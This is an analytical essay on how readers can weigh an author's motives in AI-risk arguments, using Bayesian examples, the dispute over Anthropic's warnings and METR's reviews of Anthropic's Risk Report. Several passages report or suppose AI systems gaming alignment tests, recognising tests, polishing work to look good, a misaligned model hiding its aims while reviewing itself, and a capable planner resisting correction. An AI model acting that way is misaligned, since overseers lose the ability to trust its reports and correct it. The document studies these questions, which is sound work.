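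Of the signs that a writer started with the conclusion, a one-sided essay is the easiest to spot and one of the weakest. Someone who spent a year weighing both sides may publish only the reasons that persuaded her, because she was limited to 800 words on an opinion page or was answering an essay on the other side.

Ignoring a decisive refutation is a better sign that the conclusion came first, since an honest inquirer who meets one has to change her argument or give it up. But the author must have known about the refutation and had time to respond, and it must really be decisive. In the AI debate, people on both sides believe they refuted the other side years ago. A reader who can tell that a refutation is decisive can reject the argument without knowing anything about its author, so the sign is mainly useful for judging the author's other claims that the reader can't check.

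Suppose she starts with even odds that an author's conclusion came first. She thinks 90% of conclusion-first authors write one-sidedly, compared with 70% of other authors. She also thinks 60% of conclusion-first authors would ignore a decisive refutation, compared with 15% of the others. These figures are only illustrative.

| What the reader finds | Conclusion-first authors | Other authors | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the conclusion came first |
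|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided writing | 90% | 70% | 1.3 | 56% |
| One-sided writing, and the author ignores the refutation | 60% | 15% | 4 | 84% |
| One-sided writing, but the author deals with the refutation | 40% | 85% | 0.47 | 38% |

The percentages and ratios in the last two rows cover only the response to the refutation, and she applies them to the 56% she had already reached. One-sidedness barely moves her from 50%, because most honest authors in this example are also one-sided. The response to the refutation moves her much more, and it can also clear the author.

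If ignoring a decisive refutation is itself a way of being one-sided, the reader has counted the same fault twice, and 84% is slightly too high. She should use only the ratio of 4, which takes her from even odds to 80%. Critics who list many faults in an opponent's writing often make this mistake on a larger scale, because the faults tend to occur together.

### Dates, sacrifices and agreement

Dated statements, such as old interviews and forum posts, can show that an author held the conclusion before she had the argument. Honest inquirers often do this too. Mathematicians commonly believe a theorem before they can prove it, and Kekulé may have thought of benzene's ring structure before he had evidence for it. The author's response when an earlier argument failed is more revealing. If she has defended the same conclusion with three different arguments, dropping each when it failed without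 becoming less confident, the arguments were probably not the source of her confidence. Even then, she may have had another good reason all along. Dated statements can also count in an author's favour, for example by showing that she changed her mind against her own interests.

A sacrifice such as Hinton's resignation is good evidence that someone is sincere but poor evidence of whether their conclusion came before their reasons, because people make sacrifices for beliefs they reached in all sorts of ways. In 1844, some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields because they expected Christ to return that October.

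A suspected interest is a weaker explanation for a view when people without that interest share the view. If retired engineers with no shares in AI companies are as calm about AI as those who hold shares, the shares probably don't explain the calm. But both groups may have picked up the same assumptions during their training, so their agreement doesn't show that either group started from the evidence.

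### The dispute over company warnings

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's leading AI adviser, accused Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests. According to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025), Sacks also said the company was mainly responsible for a rush of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

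Anthropic's lobbying is some evidence against the charge, but not much. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that it was the only major AI company to back SB 53, a California law that requires more transparency from leading developers. A company that wanted to hold back small rivals would presumably prefer rules that apply to them. If the law did protect large companies, it is also odd that the others didn't support it. Sacks could reply that a company which already publishes a lot about safety loses little under such a law. Anthropic also wanted stricter controls on exports of AI chips to China, which would hinder Chinese competitors as well as serving the national security purpose it gave. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", but his praise adds little because his firm had put money into the company.

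The dispute grew in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked there and at OpenAI for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In posts quoted by Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

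Coxon also said that executives, if anything, tone down their private fears when they talk to the press. This helps to test the marketing charge, because someone who exaggerates a danger to sell a product should sound more frightened in public than among colleagues. Coxon is only one source and shares the fear, but others who worked there could contradict him if he were wrong.

Critics have made several versions of the charge. Mattera's *What Are the AI Giants Really Up to?* (2026) suggests that company leaders may want people to think only they can handle the danger, so that the industry ends up regulating itself. Or they may want a slowdown whose rules make it too expensive for new competitors to enter. He argues that if they literally believed their warnings, they would talk about dismantling AI and not just slowing it down. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive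 Sales Pitch* (2026), calls the warnings "criti-hype", a term for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. But he also says the leaders think less careful people will build the technology if they don't. This answers Mattera's argument, because someone who believed that could fear AI and keep building it.

That answer is also convenient for the people who give it. An AI company that wants to make a profit has little reason to conclude that its product might kill everyone, but an obvious reason to conclude that it should build the product anyway. A reader who suspects these companies of starting from their conclusions should therefore look hardest at the step from "AI is dangerous" to "so we had better be the ones who make it".

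Several of the critics don't accuse the companies of lying. Seymour has no doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, says that the people giving these warnings believe them, but that their belief is no reason for anyone else to. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering trillion-dollar stock market flotations, and says the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not". That claim is about the warnings' effects, and it could be true even if the warnings are honest. Seymour's main objection doesn't depend on motives either. He argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat does, so it cannot form the hidden aims that AI risk arguments describe.

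The accusers have interests too. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups are spreading the claim that AI safety is a propaganda operation, and that they have their own reasons for wanting AI unregulated. He concedes that well-funded groups are also promoting the opposite message. Andreessen had already attributed his opponents' warnings partly to what they stood to gain.

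### Scott Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the corporate explanations are clearly false. His reasons are that experts without ties to the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be very stupid.

For the experts, he relies first on a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. He reports that over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and that 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. The survey was the fourth in a series by the research organisation AI Impacts. In the third, run in 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction (Grace,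 Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Alexander's "over half" is therefore at or above the top of the 2023 range.

The wording of the question matters too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 results for one question that contains the words Alexander quotes. Among 1,321 people, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. At least half of them therefore answered 5% or less, so a majority cannot have answered 10% or more. Either researchers had become more worried by 2024, or Alexander's figure comes from a differently worded question.

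Selection can also distort a survey like this, since worried researchers may be more likely to answer. In an extreme case, the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median estimate in the 40–60% range beforehand, which the researchers who questioned them attributed partly to who chose to attend. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the 2023 survey, while AI Impacts' *FAQ* maintains that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. Even if the true figures were half as high, though, many people outside the companies would still be worried, which is all Alexander needs to show that company profits don't explain the worry. More recent polling also supports him. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned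 favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

The survey does not support his stronger claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, because it covers only one side of the comparison. A lack of financial interest also does not make someone well informed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety.

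Alexander's individual witnesses are less independent of one another than his survey respondents. He counts Christiano among those who left a company and kept warning about AI, but he also quotes Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, saying in 2017 that he and Christiano were OpenAI's safety team. Geoffrey Irving, who puts the chance that "we all die" at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), wrote a paper with both men in 2018. Karpf complains that practically everyone in AI safety is also part of the Rationalist community. A survey of people who publish at the big AI conferences is better evidence against that complaint than another resignation from the same circle.

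Alexander also names Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun. He says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, though Hinton worked at Google until 2023. Bengio's case seems stronger to me because he said he regretted his life's work, and few people set out wanting to reach that conclusion. Alexander adds in brackets that LeCun isn't worried and runs a $3 billion AI company. This is the kind of charge Alexander is arguing against, and LeCun passes Alexander's own test because he was dismissing these fears long before he founded that company.

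The costly actions on Alexander's list also make the marketing explanation less likely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions as well. Neither would have had much reason to risk or give up that much money to help a former employer's share price.

### What an early belief rules out

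As evidence that the leaders' views are old, Alexander cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others about the danger from superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist, and Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he feared companies would neglect safety in a race to develop AI, and hoped they could be made to cooperate. Anthropic's recent call for companies to coordinate a slowdown is much the same. Seymour, who is not trying to help Alexander's case, agrees that technology leaders have talked like this for years and that such fears partly motivated the founding of OpenAI in 2015.

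This is strong evidence that Amodei's fear did not come from the hope of selling AI products. It is weaker evidence about why he is still afraid or how often he says so. A person can form a belief honestly and later fail to re-examine it because it has become useful, and a company can choose which of its leader's sincere beliefs to publicise.

The early dates don't show that Amodei reasoned from evidence to conclusion. If anything, they make it more likely that he reached his conclusion before he had today's arguments for it. In 2013 nobody could have based a fear of AI on the behaviour of the language models that Anthropic now tests, so if Amodei was already convinced by then, his arguments from those tests came after his conclusion. But he could have taken part in discussing a danger without being convinced of it, and he may have become more or less worried as the test results came in.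 Alexander's evidence can't settle this, because he collected it to answer an accusation about money.

His remaining argument is that the plots would be "incredibly dumb". Some evidence for this comes from a New Yorker report that he quotes for a different purpose. In 2017 Page Hedley, whom Amodei had hired as a policy adviser, proposed that OpenAI try to prevent an arms race by building a coalition of AI laboratories. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, couldn't see how this would help the company beat its competitors, and kept asking how to raise more money. If talk of catastrophe were an obvious way to raise money, we might expect Brockman to have noticed.

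Serazio would answer that investors want to own the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end history. That may be true of some investors, but the same message may not appeal to customers. Serazio himself calls AI deeply unpopular, and in more than seventy commercials for AI products he found themes meant to reassure people, such as empowerment and efficiency. Warnings might attract capital while putting off customers and inviting regulation, and nobody in this dispute has measured whether the gain outweighs the losses. Someone could also have planned to use warnings this way even if the plan was bad for business, so this is the weakest of Alexander's three arguments.

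### George Eliot's machines

Some fears of AI are much older than Amodei's. The narrator of George Eliot's *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879) watches a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and rejects the light ones. He imagines machines that draw correct conclusions, then machines that find true premises, and finally machines that repair and reproduce themselves until natural selection drives humanity out. His friend Trost replies that machines are extensions of the human body and will always need people to build and tend them.

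The LessWrong post *AI Doomerism in 1879* reproduces the chapter and remarks on how well it anticipated modern fears. In the comments, Matthew Barnett, a sceptic about AI catastrophe, argued that if people foresaw the core concern more than a century before modern machine learning, it cannot depend deeply on the technical details of today's systems. He suggested that it might instead rest on a feeling that artificial life is bad by default. Barnett also has a stake in the subject. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) published on the website of their company, Mechanize, begins by reporting that critics say their work will destroy the world.

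One commenter answered that Leonardo da Vinci believed in flying machines without understanding aerodynamics, but this doesn't show that the Wright brothers' belief in their aeroplane had nothing to do with aerodynamics. An old idea can be a reason to consider a possibility, and later evidence can make it more or less probable. Barnett replied that he was talking about people who think catastrophe is likely, not merely possible. Suppose someone now gives catastrophe a 95% chance. If she would have given it 5% on nineteenth-century reasoning and modern AI raised her estimate, then modern AI is the main source of her belief. If she would have said 95% all along, something other than the technical arguments convinced her.

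This is a good test, but we can't get its result from the date of the idea. Eliot's narrator doesn't believe his own argument. When Trost angrily asks whose premises these are, the narrator answers that nobody really holds them and compares them to walking on one's head for a show. The idea existed in 1879 and didn't convince even the character who put it forward, so people who believe it today probably have some further reason, good or bad.

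Another reply separated how soon powerful AI will arrive from how dangerous it will be when it does. Suppose someone has always thought that AI able to do everything people can would have a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrived within twenty years. If she gives such an early arrival a 5% chance, she should put the risk from it at 60% of 5%, or 3%. If progress on tests of AI ability then leads her to raise the chance of an early arrival to 70%, the risk rises to 42%. Her view of how dangerous an early arrival would be hasn't changed, so the whole increase comes from the technical evidence. Barnett objected that an earlier arrival doesn't by itself justify a higher estimate, since it was always reasonable to expect such AI eventually. He is right if her question is whether AI will ever cause a catastrophe and she thinks it equally dangerous whenever it comes, but not if she thinks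 an earlier arrival gives people less time to prepare.

Some of the people who disagreed with Barnett partly confirmed his suspicion. One said that no technical fact about current systems had influenced them more than the simple thought that building minds vastly smarter than our own seems dangerous. That person's view apparently depends little on the technical arguments. Another had become somewhat more optimistic because of language models and somewhat more worried because of newer training methods that reward a model for completing long tasks. Someone defending a fixed conclusion would be less likely to report that evidence had moved them in both directions.

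The same test applies to optimists. A commenter pointed out that people in the nineteenth century could also have said that machines are tools and tools always serve their owners. Trost says almost exactly that in Eliot's chapter. The commenter asked whether this earlier argument made today's technical arguments for safety dishonest.

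## Checking the argument itself, and what its origin still tells you

Today's technical arguments that AI is safe could be sound even if the people making them are dishonest. A reader who could verify every premise and step would not need to know the author's history. Most readers can verify only some of the steps, so they have to decide how much weight to give that history when judging the rest.

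### Why a verified argument makes its author irrelevant

Yudkowsky's essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* compares two people who make equally surprising claims about rocks to a listener, Arthur. Barry is a famous geologist, and Charles is a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record. Arthur gives Barry's claim a probability of 90% and Charles's 10%. He then asks both for a full technical case. The two cases are equally good, and the references check out. If Arthur knows enough to follow them, Barry's expertise now gives his claim a minor advantage at best.

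The term for this is screening off, which means that one piece of information makes another irrelevant once the first is known. Yudkowsky's illustration is a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. While it is running, the chance that the pavement is slippery is 90%. Someone who knows only that it is night should therefore put that chance at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night makes the pavement slippery only by way of the sprinkler. Similarly, true claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and those arguments persuade experts. An expert's opinion is a sign that good arguments exist, so it adds nothing for someone who already has the arguments:

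P(claim is true | argument and expert's opinion) = P(claim is true | argument)

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Argument Screens Off Authority* liked the conclusion but found nothing in the essay to support it, and thought one could rearrange the words to show that authority screens off evidence. The commenter is partly right. The essay's equation follows from the causal assumption that the truth affects the expert's opinion only through the arguments the listener has seen. That assumption is plausible for a published proof, but less so for the opinion of an engineer who has watched a hundred systems fail and can't fit all of that experience into an essay.

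Yudkowsky accepts limits of this kind. Good authorities are more likely to know of any counterevidence, and judging a step sometimes takes intuitions that come from thirty years of experience. If he and the physicist E. T. Jaynes made the same statement about probability, he would trust it slightly more coming from Jaynes. But when he found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, he trusted the algebra over Jaynes's reputation.

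The same reasoning applies to motives. If our reader has verified the essay's whole argument, she can ignore the motives behind it, just as a driver who has measured the fuel with a dipstick can ignore the gauge.

### Flaws that readers miss

Finding no mistake in an argument doesn't verify it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) collects figures on how often careful people get things wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Another group estimated that if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted. Serious flaws must be more common than that, because many never lead to a retraction.

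One of their examples is the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. Physicists put the chance of a disaster below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the physicists' estimate of the chance of a disaster.

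The safety case did have a flaw. It relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers would find their own planet intact however dangerous such collisions were, because a destroyed planet has no observers left. When they corrected for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The original argument was unsound, although its conclusion was probably true.

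Readers have missed gaps in AI risk arguments too. Early writers on AI risk often predicted a fast take-off, in which AI goes very quickly from modest ability to far more than human ability. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* says that these writers had not addressed many possible counterarguments, and that a number of readers became much more sympathetic to a slow take-off after other people published some. The post claims only that very high confidence in a fast take-off was unreasonable at the time, not that there is now a consensus against the idea.

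An argument's origin can be evidence of hidden flaws because of what Ord and colleagues call expectation bias. When nobody understands a system well, modellers have to choose among several imperfect models, and people who want a particular answer tend to reach it. Ord and colleagues expect this to bias an experiment's advocates towards finding it safe and protestors towards finding it dangerous. A reader who may have missed a flaw should therefore consider which answer the author wanted.

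### From the argument to its conclusion

A lower probability that an argument is sound doesn't lower the probability of its conclusion by the same amount. Let C mean that the conclusion is true and S that the argument is sound. Then:

P(C) = P(S) × P(C | S) + (1 − P(S)) × P(C | not S)

Ord and colleagues apply this formula to catastrophes, but it works for any conclusion. Suppose the essay's author claims that, given the premises, there is a 90% chance that people will lose control of advanced AI, so P(C | S) is 0.9. If the argument were unsound, our reader would fall back on everything else she knows and say 10%, so P(C | not S) is 0.1. Before reading the interview, she thinks the argument has a 60% chance of being sound, so her probability for the conclusion is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.58. The interview lowers her confidence in the argument to 40%, and her probability for the conclusion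 to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.42.

These numbers are also invented. Lowering the probability that the argument is sound from 60% to 40% requires a likelihood ratio of 4/9, which would be right if 40% of sound arguments and 90% of flawed ones started from the conclusion. That is a harsh view of conclusion-first arguments, yet it lowers the probability of the conclusion by only 16 percentage points.

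How far the interview lowers the reader's confidence also depends on what else she believes. If she had other strong reasons to worry and would still say 50% without the essay, the same interview would take her only from 74% to 66%. People in the AI debate have very different starting estimates. Some start high and want evidence to bring their estimate down, while others start low and need persuading. Two people can distrust an author equally and still change their minds by different amounts.

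Possible flaws matter most when an author's estimate is extreme. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed, she should put the risk at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. When an estimate is that low, almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the physicists have made a mistake.

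Suppose an optimist calculates a 1 in 10,000 chance of an AI catastrophe. A reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and without it she would put the risk at 5%. Her own estimate should then be about 0.5%, fifty times the optimist's. If a pessimist calculates 99% and she has the same doubts, her estimate should be about 90%. This correction applies even if neither author is biased, but it is larger when the argument has a suspicious history.

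### After the argument passes a check

Now suppose the reader sends the essay to a reviewer who passes 95% of sound arguments and only 7.5% of flawed ones, and it passes. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 95 divided by 7.5, or about 12.7. Without the interview, the pass raises her odds that the argument is sound from 3:2 to 19:1, or 95%, and her probability for the conclusion to 0.86. With the interview, it raises the odds from 2:3 to about 8.4:1, or 89%, and the probability for the conclusion to about 0.82. The author's history lowered that probability by 16 points before the review, and lowers it by between 4 and 5 points after. If the reviewer never passed a flawed argument, her probability for the conclusion after a pass would be 0.9 with or without the interview, as in Yudkowsky's case of the two technical arguments about rocks.

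This assumes that a flawed conclusion-first argument is as easy to catch as any other flawed argument. But the author may have spent years showing drafts to reviewers like this one and rewriting whatever they objected to. Some of that rewriting fixes mistakes, which makes the argument more likely to be sound, but some only moves them to places where these reviewers don't look. If 30% of flawed arguments pass review after such rewriting, the likelihood ratio of a pass falls to about 3.2.

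| Probability of the conclusion | Before the review | After a pass, if 7.5% of flawed arguments pass | After a pass, if 30% of flawed arguments pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument starts with a 60% chance of being sound | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| The argument starts with a 40% chance of being sound | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

An ordinary argument that passes the check reaches 0.86, while a polished conclusion-first argument that passes reaches only 0.64. The 22-point gap is wider than it was before the check. Checking removes most of the discount for a suspicious origin, unless the author selected the argument because it would pass that check.

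The remedy is a check the author couldn't prepare for. Suppose a second reviewer, who looks for different kinds of mistakes and has never dealt with the author, also passes 95% of sound arguments and 7.5% of flawed ones, including polished ones. If this reviewer passes the essay as well, the probability of its conclusion rises from 0.64 to 0.87. Ord and colleagues similarly recommend that other people independently repeat the calculations in risk assessments, and that a "red" team of devil's advocates argue for the danger while a "blue" team tries to assess it objectively.

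Polishing an argument has also become easy. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that seem to be improving faster at making their work look good than at making it good, especially where the work is hard to check. Having another copy of the same system review the work helps, but has systematic limits. A writer on either side who asks such a system to strengthen a draft may therefore get one that passes more reviews without being any sounder.

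Tests of the AI systems themselves have the same weakness. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that companies report their models' scores on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's aims match what its developers intend. But it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game those tests. If it did, a dangerous model would also score well, so a high score gives an optimist much less evidence than it seems to.

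### Counting a suspicion once

Suspicion about an author is a good reason to look harder for mistakes, but a reader who finds one can easily count the suspicion twice. Suppose the interview leads our reader to look up the essay's dozen examples of misbehaving AI systems, and she finds that the author has misdescribed three. She should then ask how well the other nine support the premise. If she counts those nine as only five or six because the author is biased, she penalizes the essay twice for the same fault. The bias was her reason to expect misdescribed examples, and she now knows how many there are.

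She may still use the author's history to judge points she hasn't checked, such as whether the nine examples are typical. The three errors are relevant there too, because they show how carefully the author handles evidence. They show this better than the interview, which only gave her a reason to guess.

If the error ruins the whole argument, P(S) falls to 0 and the probability of the conclusion falls to 0.1. It would be a mistake to lower it further because of the author's motives, since that 10% came from everything the reader knew apart from the essay. A critic makes the same mistake about optimism arguments by finding an error in a company's reassurance and then treating the company's profits as further evidence of danger.

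The calculation behind the 0.64 in the table above uses the author's history twice, which is legitimate because the two uses concern different facts. The lower starting figure reflects how often conclusion-first arguments are flawed, and the higher pass rate reflects how often their flaws get past a reviewer. Each figure needs its own evidence. An interview in which someone admits to ten years of certainty supports the lower starting figure, but it doesn't show that they polished the essay to withstand reviewers.

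### What a reader can check in the two arguments

The typical AI risk and AI optimism arguments described at the start of this report both include some steps that an outsider can check and others that depend on the author's judgement.

| Argument | Step | What a reader can check | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Developers are trying to build systems that plan better than people | Companies' stated aims and the systems they release | Whether and when they will succeed |
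| Risk | Training does not reliably give a system the intended goals | Documented cases of misbehaviour | Whether those cases are typical, and whether stronger systems will be similar |
| Risk | A capable planner with the wrong goals would have a reason to resist correction | The reasoning, since correction would keep it from reaching its goals | Whether real systems will pursue goals in this way |
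| Risk | People may permanently lose control | Very little | Whether the resistance would succeed, and whether anyone could undo it |
| Optimism | Developers can test and retrain a system as often as they like | That they do test and retrain | Whether the tests find hidden faults, and whether competitors leave them enough time |
| Optimism | Customers drop products that ignore their instructions | Sales and cancellations | Whether customers would notice the dangerous faults |
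| Optimism | Most faults show up in weak systems first | The history of faults so far | Whether the worst faults will also show up early |
| Optimism | Developers will probably correct dangerous tendencies in time | Very little | Whether today's corrections will work on much stronger systems |

In both arguments, the reader can check a good deal about present systems but very little about future ones. An author who wants a particular conclusion has the most freedom when inferring from present systems to future ones, so an objection about the argument's origins matters most at that step.

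Checking an argument's easy steps closes only part of the gap between a trusting reader and a suspicious one. Suppose an argument has four steps, all of which must hold, and their chances of holding are independent. The trusting reader gives each step an 88% chance, and so gives the whole argument 60%. The suspicious reader gives each step 80%, and so gives the whole argument 41%. If both readers verify the same two steps, their figures rise to 77% and 64%, which narrows the gap from 19 points to 13. In practice the gap may shrink even less, because the steps people can check are often the ones they already doubted little.

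*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, argues against rejecting every probability that rests on judgement. In risk management, probabilities are often imprecise and contested, and people have to extract them from experts' qualitative assessments. Waiting for better ones has its own risks. If this is right, readers can't avoid relying on somebody's judgement, so it makes sense to ask whose.

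### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Misalignment here means that a model has aims or tendencies its developers did not intend. This is an optimism argument about a short period, from a company with an obvious interest in the answer. The case also involves an outside check and evidence that the public can't see.

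The argument rests on eight main claims, several of which depend heavily on Anthropic's judgement. One of these is that the company has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong. Another, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, relies partly on experience with earlier models. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations, that dangerous abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In the report, Anthropic's own model, Claude, also reviews the assessment. A favourable verdict from Claude would be weak evidence, since a model hiding dangerous aims would also have a reason to give one.

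METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

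METR doubted that Anthropic's argument was sound but still thought its conclusion probable, so P(C | not S) in the formula was high. Suppose a reader gives a 95% probability that the risk was low if the argument is sound, and 85% if it isn't. If suspicion of Anthropic's motives lowers her confidence in the argument from 60% to 40%, her overall probability that the risk was low falls only from 91% to 89%. She is relying mainly on METR's view of what the models could do, which will stop being reassuring once the models can do more.

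An earlier review followed the same pattern. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might automate research and development. The report relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was too small and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because its own tests had since indicated that the model could not do such work in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it could.

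By November, METR's agreement on this risk had become more qualified. METR again accepted in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models of mid-July, but it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Readers have to take part of this on trust. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these led them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had carefully checked everything in the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring. Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review or redact any of it. It redacted nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change during the process. But the review was "relatively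 lightweight" and used only the company's internal version of the report, whereas for a pilot review in 2025 METR had obtained further non-public evidence from Anthropic, in writing and in conversation.

Giving a reviewer better access doesn't always give the public more to check. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers. That reason would apply whether or not the evidence was embarrassing, so the redactions alone are a poor sign that Anthropic was hiding bad news. But readers have to rely on METR's judgment of the redacted evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

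The reviewers' independence is also in dispute. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the legal standard of independence for accountants, and adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

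Friendship with Anthropic's staff could explain why METR agreed that the risk was low, but it is a poor explanation for why METR called the company's case far from adequate. Gyges's charge is therefore a better reason to doubt METR's agreement than to doubt its criticisms. Outsiders can check part of the agreement by testing what Anthropic's released models can do. But the report also covers unreleased models, which outsiders can't test, so readers have to rely on what Anthropic and its reviewers say about them.

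## Discounting evidence chosen by an advocate

People who can't examine the evidence themselves have to rely on someone else's account, and that person decides what to include. Evidence is filtered when the person selecting it wants a particular conclusion believed. The selection can mislead even if every item is true and accurately described.

The hired advocate in Yudkowsky's parable works at an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Some signs, such as a blue stamp, make a box more likely to contain the diamond, but none is certain. The advocate offers his services to both owners, and the owner of box B pays more. He therefore lists true statements in favour of box B, such as that it has a blue stamp, and leaves out everything that favours box A.

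His conclusion depended on which owner paid more, so it is evidence about the diamond only if owners pay more when they expect him to find good arguments. A buyer who ignored the whole speech would still lose evidence, because box B does have a blue stamp, and blue stamps are more common on boxes with diamonds. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that the buyer should take account of both the blue stamp and the fact that a speaker who chooses his statements this way mentioned it.

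In the essay's example, a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at first. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If he had decided beforehand to report those three flips whatever they showed, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, bringing them to 8 to 1. If he reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are 1 to 16. The same true report therefore supports opposite conclusions, depending on how he chose which flips to report.

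In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky explained that the buyer's estimate should rise with each point the advocate makes and drop sharply when the advocate stops, because the buyer then knows no more are coming. Another commenter added that weak points at the start are already a bad sign, since people usually begin with their best.

### Ten findings about AI

As an invented example, suppose ten findings bear on how dangerous AI is. Each has a 60% chance of being alarming if the danger is high and a 40% chance if it is low, independently of the others. A reader starts with even odds between high and low danger, then reads an essay that accurately reports five alarming findings.

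If the author picked five findings before knowing how they came out, the reader doesn't need to discount them. One alarming finding has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5. Five alarming findings together have a ratio of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which raises her probability from 50% to 88%.

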